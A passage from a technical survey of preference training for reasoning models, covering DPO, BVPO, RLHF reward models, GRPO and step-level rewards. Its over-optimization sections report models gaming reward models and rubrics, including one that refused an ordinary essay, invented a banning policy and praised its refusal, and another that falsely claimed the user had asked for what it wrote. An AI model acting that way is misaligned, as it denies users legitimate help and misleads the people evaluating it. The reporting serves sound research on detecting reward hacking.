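The same thing happened with general ability, though the effect was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model's average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2.

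For a simpler kind of model, they proved that this can work. Logistic regression sorts points into two classes with a straight boundary. A list of weights, or vector, describes each model, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training on pairs moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, and the part of that difference pointing in the true direction is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. With the right training settings and enough dimensions, the student is very likely to improve if

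$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0,$$

where $s$ measures how far the errors in that difference line up with the student's own errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.8 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. These correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 60% and 53%. The first term is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so both teachers can be much worse than the student and still improve it, provided $s$ is small. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so $s$ is usually close to zero. The student must also stop in time, before it starts to fit the teachers' errors. Real language models learn from much the same text, so their errors may be more alike than the proof assumes.

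Geng and colleagues then tested how large the difference in quality needs to be. They made 21 preference datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The benefit of training an 8-billion-parameter student model grew with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the better response mattered less. The student gained 2.1 points even when the better responses came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 11.4 points below it.

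The student got worse when the better response in each pair came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the worse one from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. During training, the probabilities of both responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behavior, because both responses were much better than the student's own. This gives developers a reason to take the worse response from a poor model rather than from one nearly as good as the model that wrote the better response.

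Using model size as the label introduced little error. GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs in the paper's best dataset. Relabeling that dataset with GPT-4o's judgements gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels.

### Olmo 3's preference stage

Ettinger and colleagues applied the idea to long reasoning traces when they trained Olmo 3 Think. They used preference training to improve the model's reasoning, with no human labels. Until then, most developers of reasoning models had left out preference training, which they saw as a way to match people's tastes rather than to improve ability.

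They paired Qwen3 32B's traces and answers with Qwen3 0.6B's partly because few models with visible reasoning were available. The usual alternative, in which a judge ranks responses from many different models, would have needed a wide choice of them. They made 200,000 pairs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and used 150,000 for the 7-billion-parameter one. About a third of the 200,000 prompts were chat or instruction-following requests, just under 10% were mathematics, and about 12% were code.

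The developers applied their SFT filters for topic and model identity only to the better responses, because they thought mistakes in the worse ones could make the contrast more useful. Experiments with long traces take a lot of compute, so they first compared mixes of prompts using short responses with no thinking traces. They then generated traces for the three best mixes and chose among those.

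Training made one pass through the pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the learning rate was 0.00000008, about 600 times lower than in SFT. Ettinger and colleagues treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune, because training on more pairs eventually hurt some skills. They saw this in Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a chain of thought. Its scores on chat and logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stopped improving or fell, while its score on competition mathematics was still rising. The best number of pairs therefore depends on which skills the developer values most.

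To find out whether the contrast mattered, the developers took an Olmo checkpoint that had finished SFT and trained one copy on the better responses alone and another on the pairs:

| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (better responses) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (worse responses) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
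| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the better responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered Olmo's score on every test, even though Qwen3 32B is a much stronger model. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that these responses were weaker than the examples Olmo had already learned from, so copying them made it worse. Training may also have stopped during a temporary dip like the one Ren and colleagues observed when a model starts to imitate new traces.

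DPO avoids much of this problem because it doesn't train the model to copy everything in the better response. Both Qwen models share habits of wording and layout. The better response makes these habits more likely and the worse one makes them less likely, so the effects partly cancel. The model is left to learn mostly what the larger Qwen model does and the smaller one doesn't, such as carrying a calculation through to the end. But instruction following fell by 4.5 points under DPO, slightly more than under SFT.

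DPO's benefit also persisted after RL. In single runs of 1,000 steps, RL raised the SFT model's AIME 2025 score from 57.6 to 62.4, about what DPO had achieved alone, and the DPO model's score from 62.7 to 64.2. After RL, the averages over ten tests were 71.9 without DPO and 74.1 with it. RL improved the weaker SFT model more, but not enough to match the DPO model. The DPO model was also more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that DPO enabled the model to solve new problems, not just to solve the same ones more consistently.

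Work on Olmo 3 Instruct provides separate evidence that the contrast between better and worse responses matters. The developers updated an older method, in which a GPT model ranks responses, by using a better judge and better models to generate the responses. The average score over nine tests was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the previous generation's data. Ensuring that weak models generated some of the responses raised the average to 56.3, and always using the lowest-rated response as the worse one in each pair raised it to 57.4. Pairs labeled by model size gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4, so the GPT judge's preferences added information that model size alone did not provide.

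Larger models also tend to write longer responses, and in a fifth of the Instruct model's size-labeled pairs, the better response was at least 564 tokens longer. For that model, the developers removed chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the model's mathematics scores at first, but the model ended up stronger after RL, perhaps because shorter responses made better use of the limited length allowed during RL.

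### One answer, many traces

Even a correctly labeled pair gives a noisy signal when the label concerns only the answer. A model can reach the same answer $y$ through a huge number of different traces $z$, and the probability of the answer is the sum over all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x).$$

Ideally, DPO would compare these totals for the better and worse answers, but there are too many traces to add up, so developers use the one trace the model happened to write for each answer. If a good answer followed a rambling trace and a bad answer followed a tidy one, training reinforces the rambling. Another sample from the same model might have had the opposite effect. This noise averages out over enough data, but it makes each update less reliable.

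Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise with bias-variance optimized preference optimization (BVPO), published in October 2025. They collect one set of pairs with thinking turned on and another with an empty thinking block, then mix the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BVPO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{empty}}.$$

The loss with an empty reasoning block has no variance from sampling traces, but it is biased because it measures how the model answers without reasoning. The mixture has $\alpha^2$ times the trace-sampling variance of the ordinary loss, so an even mixture cuts that variance to a quarter.

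The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the variance of the trace-based update and the bias of the empty-block update. Suppose that, in one dimension, the trace-based update is right on average but has a variance of 4, while the empty-block update has no variance but is always wrong by 1. The mean squared error of the mixture is $4\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$. Its minimum is 0.8, at $\alpha = 0.2$, compared with 4 for the trace-based update alone and 1 for the empty-block update alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best mixture is never worse than the better of its two parts. But calculating the best $\alpha$ requires the ideal update, which nobody can compute, so in practice developers have to tune it.

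They tested BVPO on three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Each model wrote five responses to every prompt in a set of general conversations. A reward model scored the final answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. With thinking turned on, the results were:

| Starting model | ArenaHard: before | DPO | BVPO | Mathematics: before | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
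| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4.4 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.3 | 19.1 | 24.2 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 65.4 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

ArenaHard measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to GPT-4's, and the mathematics score is an average of six tests. BVPO beat DPO in every comparison in the table. Its largest lead on any chat test was 7.8 points, on AlpacaEval 2 with the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper highlights a mathematics gain of up to 4.0 points over the starting model, but ordinary DPO gained 3.1 points over that same model. Preference training on everyday conversation did not damage mathematical reasoning in any of the three models.

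BVPO's advantage was clearer with thinking turned off. On ArenaHard, DPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score in this mode from 65.2 to 61.6, while BVPO raised it to 66.8. This is partly expected, because BVPO trains directly on responses without thinking. It also uses a second set of pairs, so some of its lead may come from the additional data rather than less noise.

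## Reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences

Unlike DPO, RLHF learns from responses the model generates during training. The reward model usually scores only the final answer, but training also changes the chain of thought. Two studies from late 2025 measured the effects, one in ordinary conversation and one in programming, mathematics and instruction following.

### Training the reward model

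A reward model learns from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies DPO:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the better response scores 3 and the worse one scores 1, the probability is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. Training minimizes the loss $-\log P$, which is 0.13 for this pair. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 2.13, and training would raise the better response's score relative to the worse one's.

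The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 3 therefore means little on its own, and the scores have no upper limit. They are useful for comparing responses to the same prompt.

For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 response pairs. About 46,000 came from the public HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets. For the rest, the stronger of two DeepSeek models answered a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and the weaker one answered the real prompt. The team labeled the weaker model's response as the better one, reversing the usual order, so the reward model could not get these pairs right just by favoring the stronger model.

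### How a score for the answer changes the reasoning

In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(4+0+0+4)/4}$, or about 1.41. The advantages are therefore about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. In the simple version that Wang and colleagues used, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases

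$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t}),$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of response $i$ and $|o_i|$ is the response's length. The advantage has no subscript $t$, so every token in a response gets the same one, including the tokens of its reasoning. Training makes the whole of the fourth response more likely and the whole of the first less likely. The two middle responses have no effect.

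If the reasoning for the fourth response began by listing the user's requirements and the reasoning for the first did not, the update makes such lists more likely, even though the reward model's input didn't include them. The update also reinforces everything else in that reasoning trace, including any pointless digression. Over thousands of groups, habits that tend to precede better answers should become more common, while the updates to irrelevant habits should roughly cancel out.

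Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are close. Scores of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 give the same advantages as 2, 4, 4 and 6, so a difference that may be noise gets as much weight as a clear one. Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but skip the division, so the advantages for the first set would range only from −0.1 to 0.1.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that a single GRPO update, with rewards only for correct final answers, shifted Qwen3-8B's internal activations toward its thinking mode. The model has both thinking and non-thinking modes. Reinforcing correct responses and penalizing wrong ones each caused this shift. The rewards were verifiable, but GRPO distributes a reward model's scores over a response's tokens in the same way.

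### Thinking before ordinary conversation

Bhaskar and colleagues trained matched pairs of models, one that wrote a chain of thought before each response and one that didn't, to measure how much thinking helps with requests such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Their 40 runs covered the base and assistant-trained ("Instruct") versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO, PPO, and a form of DPO with response pairs sampled from the model being trained.

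Most runs began with SFT on about 6,000 prompts to teach the format. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the examples. Because its real chain of thought is hidden, the researchers asked it to write out a plan before each response. The non-thinking models trained on the same responses with the plans removed. RL then used 7,560 prompts, drawn mostly from real conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored only the final response. Averages over three chat benchmarks were:

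| Starting model | Before RL, no thinking | Before RL, thinking | After GRPO, no thinking | After GRPO, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with SFT | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with SFT | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with SFT | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with SFT | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no SFT ("Zero") | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
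| Qwen2.5-7B, no SFT ("Zero") | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

The averages can be negative because one benchmark, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100.

The thinking model finished ahead in every row, but RL doesn't account for the whole lead. When the base models had SFT first, the thinking versions were already 4.4 and 6.8 points ahead before RL, which narrowed their leads to 3.3 and 3.7. In the Instruct models, RL widened the lead from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen. The Zero runs are the clearest evidence that RL can make thinking useful for chat, because neither version had a meaningful lead at the start and the thinking versions finished more than 5 points ahead.

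Thinking also helped in every DPO comparison and in every PPO comparison except one, in which the two Llama models tied at 25.2.

The Zero version of Llama also beat Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat, by 15.6 to 10.1, although Meta had trained its model on more than 25 million examples. The Zero version was much weaker on general knowledge, scoring 56.2 on MMLU-Redux to the Instruct model's 70.0. When Bhaskar and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, without training it to do so, its average on two chat benchmarks and a creative writing test fell from 39.2 to 20.7.

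The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to compare reasoning traces from before and after RL. After SFT, the best model usually planned an answer section by section. After RL, which scored only the final responses, it more often listed the requirements first, grouped related ideas, and went back to revise its plan.

The chains of thought were short compared with those typical for mathematics problems. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 260 tokens of reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off at 127 tokens lowered the model's chat score from 35.4 to 27.2, and prompting the model to continue past 512 tokens raised the score from 35.4 to 37.5.

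Training a model on several kinds of task together may change how it reasons. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained a model on mathematics, chat and instruction following together and shows two of its reasoning traces. Neither has the clear, structured planning seen in models trained on a single kind of task, but two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

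All three chat benchmarks use language models as judges, so Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a small blind test with human judges. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B beat the non-thinking version on 62% of 50 prompts. This supports the main result only weakly, because 50 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

### Skills that did not carry over

Preference training made the models worse at following exact instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally scored 75.6 on IFEval. The thinking version scored 72.3 after SFT and 57.1 after GRPO, while the non-thinking version ended at 61.2. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether a response follows an instruction such as "do not use commas". The thinking version also scored lower than the original model on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles (10.8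 versus 13.3).

Learning to think about chat did not give the models an advantage in mathematics either. After training, the thinking version scored 45.2 on MATH-500, the same as the original model, while the non-thinking version scored 50.6.

Training on mathematics improved chat even less. Four open models trained mainly on mathematics had average scores between 8.2 and 37.4 on the chat benchmarks and a creative writing test, compared with 42.4 to 54.1 for the four thinking models trained with SFT and then GRPO on chat. Three of the mathematics models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the comparison reflects the subject of the training more than the use of RL. Preference training on chat raised the best of the four mathematics models, OpenThinker2-7B, from 37.4 to only 40.5.

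Training on both subjects together, in alternating batches of chat and mathematics, worked better. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.0 on MATH-500, close to the 24.7 it reached with mathematics alone. It scored 33.2 on WildBench, compared with 38.1 with chat alone, and its AlpacaEval 2 score was much lower than with chat alone, at 39.0 compared with 52.3. The mixed run had the same total number of steps as the others, so it trained for only half as many on each subject.

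### Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage

Wang and colleagues started from stronger reasoning models and trained for longer. They took the RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data but removed mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checks are more reliable. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. For the 8-billion-parameter thinking model, the scores were:

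| Test | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction-following RL | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 81.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 23.2 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 41.4 |

RLHF raised scores by 18.2 points on ArenaHard, 10.6 on LiveCodeBench and 3.5 on AIME 2025, but lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points. A language model judges ArenaHard, so some of that gain could come from learning to write answers that such judges score highly. This explanation is less likely for the coding and mathematics gains because automatic checks score those tests.

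Wang and colleagues credit the gains in reasoning to shorter responses, which are more likely to finish within the length limit. Their setup encouraged brevity because training responses were limited to 12,000 tokens. If the model had not finished reasoning by then, the reward model received the unfinished text and usually gave it a low score. On LiveCodeBench, a related model that can run with or without thinking wrote much shorter reasoning after RLHF and became more accurate at every level of difficulty.

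This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because RLHF could have improved the reasoning and shortened it at the same time. Giving the SFT model a much higher token limit would test this. If it was mainly running out of tokens, most of the gap should disappear. Comparing accuracy only on problems that both models finish would separate better reasoning from better use of the limit. Another experiment could replace the reward model with a simple penalty for unfinished or repetitive text. If that produced the same gains, human preferences would have contributed little.

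Shortening the reasoning doesn't always help, and probably helps only while there is unnecessary text to remove. The next stage, instruction-following RL, cut the related model's reasoning on coding problems by another 20%, and its accuracy fell by half a point. In the thinking model, that stage also erased most of the earlier gain on AIME 2025.

### Repairing instruction following

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in IFEval scores partly to the reward model, which can give high scores to responses that break strict instructions. For example, a helpful closing sentence may push a response over its word limit. They also note that the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, so the training affected the same kind of request. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar drop with different models and a different reward model, so the problem is not specific to one training setup.

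Instruction-following RL can repair the loss, but a program that counts words gives full marks to a terrible summary of the right length. For the thinking models, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the check with the reward model:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z_i) & \text{if the response meets every requirement,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the reward model's score after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A response that meets the requirements gets 1.5 if its score is average for the group and 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average. A response that breaks a requirement gets 0, however well written it is.

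This training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 45.5 to 83.3 but lowered its ArenaHard score by 3.6 points. It used the same categories of instruction as IFEval, so some of the improvement came from practicing for the test.

A better reward model may prevent the damage. Wang and colleagues suggested using a large reward model that writes out its reasoning, and Yang and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model of this kind for Nemotron-Cascade 2. That choice may be one reason RLHF did so little harm to Nemotron-Cascade 2's instruction following.

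### Choosing a reward model and prompts

Larger reward models usually give better results. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same kind of data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, they scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2. When these reward models were used to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the largest led to the best style-adjusted ArenaHard score and to an AIME 2025 score about 3% higher than the smallest did. The gains from the smallest reward model came largely from encouraging longer responses.

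Training with the small reward model also tended to collapse. Wang and colleagues extended the stable part of the run from 350 to 950 steps with two changes. They gave each response equal weight regardless of its length, and squeezed the rewards to between −1 and 1 so that an extreme score couldn't dominate an update. Throughout, they also used a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the second change, the ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so the extra steps seem to have improved style more than substance. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without any of these measures.

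A model that reasons well can make a poor reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to output a single score, it achieved 46.4 on RewardBench in thinking mode, about the same as guessing, and 91.7 with thinking turned off.

Bhaskar and colleagues found even larger differences between reward models of the same size. With thinking turned on, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.0 on chat when trained with Skywork-V2, 35.4 with the older Skywork model used in the main study, and 14.8 with ArmoRM. The Skywork-V2 run also lowered the MMLU-Redux score from 61.1 after SFT to 47.7, a larger loss than with ArmoRM, although they conclude that a strong reward model can improve chat while maintaining other skills.

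The prompts also need to resemble those in the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues found that RLHF often became unstable or collapsed when they didn't, so they reused prompts from the preference data. This solves only part of the problem because the responses also change during training, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The further the responses move from the examples the reward model learned from, the more it has to extrapolate.

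Within those limits, realistic and difficult prompts seem to help. Bhaskar and colleagues got an average chat score of 35.4 with their conversation prompts, 32.2 with the simpler prompts of a popular preference dataset, and 25.5 with a random sample of Tülu 3's SFT prompts, many of which concern mathematics or attempts to bypass safety training.

### Over-optimization

*RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes the classic 2023 finding on reward hacking that raising the score from a learned reward model past a certain point lowers the score from a more trustworthy model.

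Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether thinking makes a model more likely to exploit flaws in the reward by planting one. They gave every response containing the word "absolutely" a bonus of half a standard deviation. After 70 training steps, 96% of the thinking model's responses contained the word, compared with 19% of the non-thinking model's. By step 100, both were above 90%. They also looked for flaws the models had found on their own. During ordinary RL, both models' responses grew by about 170 words. The non-thinking model added more bullet points, while the thinking model more often praised its own answer or ended by inviting another message.

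In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale. Asking people to rate every response would have been impractical, so they treated gpt-oss-120b's judgements as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, used those models as judges to train other models, and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

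When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, every trained model eventually exploited them. The training judge's scores rose close to the maximum of 9 while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this decline, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of whether a judge would fail. The 14-billion-parameter judge reached 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and still failed as a source of rewards.

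Training judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores did not solve the problem, even though gpt-oss-120b's scores also kept rising. When asked for an essay on personal habits, one Llama-3.1-8B model refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, added a line marking the end of the response, and then wrote a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found much the same pattern in all 100 of the model's responses they inspected. The judges had picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its strengths, and the model had learned to exploit one of them.

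The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses, the model scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's judging instructions to warn about this behavior didn't stop the trick from working.

This is a reason to be cautious about high chat scores after preference training. Bhaskar and colleagues' best model, also based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beat GPT-4o on WildBench and AlpacaEval 2. But their GRPO runs lasted only 120 steps, while the deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment took hold after about 700 to 1,000. The models that learned to deceive also wrote no chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't show whether a visible one would reveal the strategy.

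### Comparisons and rubrics as rewards

Reward models that reason often compare two responses, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for each one. Liu and colleagues compared each response with every other response in its group and used the share of comparisons it won as its reward. In a group of eight, a response that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size, and training took about six times as long as with single scores. *RRC* (2026) also turns a reasoning reward model's judgements into rewards by ranking the responses. Comparisons did not prevent deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where a model trained with them scored 90.8% on creative writing by claiming that the user had asked for things its response happened to include.

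A rubric makes the judgement more explicit by listing what a good response should contain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual reward:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k} w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if a judge decides that the response meets it and 0 if not. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a response meets the first and last, its reward is 4/6, or 0.67.

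A rubric can fail even when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then asked leading models to compare its responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model had learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities it left out. Liu and colleagues also found that adding rubrics to a judge that didn't reason failed to prevent over-optimization.

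*Rubric Dropout* tries to make this harder by removing some of the criteria at random at each step. To check for problems, it also scores responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge can be wrong too, as gpt-oss-120b was, so people still need to read a sample of the responses.

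Other researchers study the weaknesses of judges under controlled conditions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can detect when a model starts to exploit them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known flaws a model trained against a particular judge will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before RL.

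## Whether to reward the reasoning or only the answer

Rewarding the answer changes the reasoning indirectly, but developers can also reward the reasoning directly. They can give one reward for the reasoning and answer together, or a separate reward for each step. They can also add small rewards for the language, format or length of the text. Developers often combine these methods, so even when the reward model scores only answers, other rewards may still directly shape the reasoning.

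### What developers disclose

| Model | Reward | Text it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Helpfulness | Answer only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harmlessness | Reasoning and answer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language consistency | Reasoning |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Human preference | Answer only, unless the reasoning is unfinished |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Language-mixing penalty | Reasoning and answer |
| MiniMax-M1 | General quality | Apparently both |
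| Qwen3 | General quality | Not disclosed |

DeepSeek gave its helpfulness reward model only the final answer because it wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its harmlessness reward model received the whole response, since harmful content can appear anywhere in it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained this second model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so for safety prompts the reward depended directly on what the chain of thought contained.

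For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA removed the reasoning before scoring, unless the response never finished reasoning.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) discusses how hard it is to assess responses with long chains of thought. This suggests that MiniMax gave its reward model the reasoning, but the paper does not say so explicitly. Alibaba has not said whether the preference rewards for Qwen3 covered the reasoning. Researchers who find something odd in Qwen3's reasoning therefore can't tell whether Alibaba directly trained the model to produce it.

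### Scoring each step

An answer-only reward arrives once, after what may be thousands of tokens, and carries no information about which steps helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. With rewards for each step, as Pan and colleagues write it, training instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x, y_{\le \tau_k})\right],$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, $R_k$ is the reward for step $k$, and $y_{\le \tau_k}$ is everything the model has written by the end of that step. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step four. An answer-only reward gives it 0. Step rewards might be 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the good steps still earn credit. A plain sum has its own weakness, though: if every acceptable step earns a point, the model can earn more by splitting one step into two.

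People supplied the first labels for individual reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. Feedback on answers needed fewer labels to achieve a low rate of wrong answers, but achieving a low rate of reasoning mistakes required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. They recommend answer-only feedback where a reliable and complete check exists, and step feedback elsewhere, such as in education, where the steps themselves matter to the reader.

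*AutoPRM* (2024) adopts an earlier definition of an error. An annotator looks for the first step that is wrong or that makes the correct answer unreachable unless the model revises it. The annotator labels every step before that point correct and every later step incorrect. This rule suits short solutions in which the model doesn't revise its steps. In modern reasoning traces, a model may make a mistake, detect it and start again, and the rule would label the correction incorrect too.

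In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected labels on a much larger scale. They first fine-tuned a model to put each step of a solution on a new line. Human labelers then marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. The training set included 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, which left 500 for evaluation.

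The choice of solutions was as important as their number. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) says that only about 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, the current process reward model ranked several solutions to each problem, and the labelers received the wrong ones it scored highest. Such solutions expose specific weaknesses in the reward model, which learns little from obvious mistakes. Labeling was too expensive for Lightman and colleagues to test these decisions at full scale.

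### Step labels without human labelers

That expense led researchers to automate the work. The most common method scores a step by the share of sampled continuations that reach the known answer, so six successes out of eight give a score of 0.75. Some developers also use this method to make preference pairs. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how Math-Shepherd and similar projects used it, and how later projects added a tree search to get more labels from the same sampling. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) is one of those later projects.

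Such a score estimates the chance of success from that point, not whether the step is valid. A false step may score well because a strong model can recover from it, and a valid step towards a difficult method may score badly because the model can't carry the method out.

*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. This removes much of the guesswork in labeling, but only for mathematics that can be translated into Lean.

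Outside mathematics, a language model usually does the labeling. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models to answer medical questions from evidence, and a judge scores each step against the parts of a rubric that apply to it. The judge assesses how the first step frames the question, what evidence a search looks for, and how a step that follows a search appraises and applies the results. The method then compares each step with others taken from a similar position, so a model doesn't lose credit just for facing a harder situation.

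Judges agree much less about reasoning than about answers. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for documents before answering, with step labels from QwQ-32B. When the researchers labeled the steps of 50 responses themselves, they agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time. They also compared its labels with those of a frontier model, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

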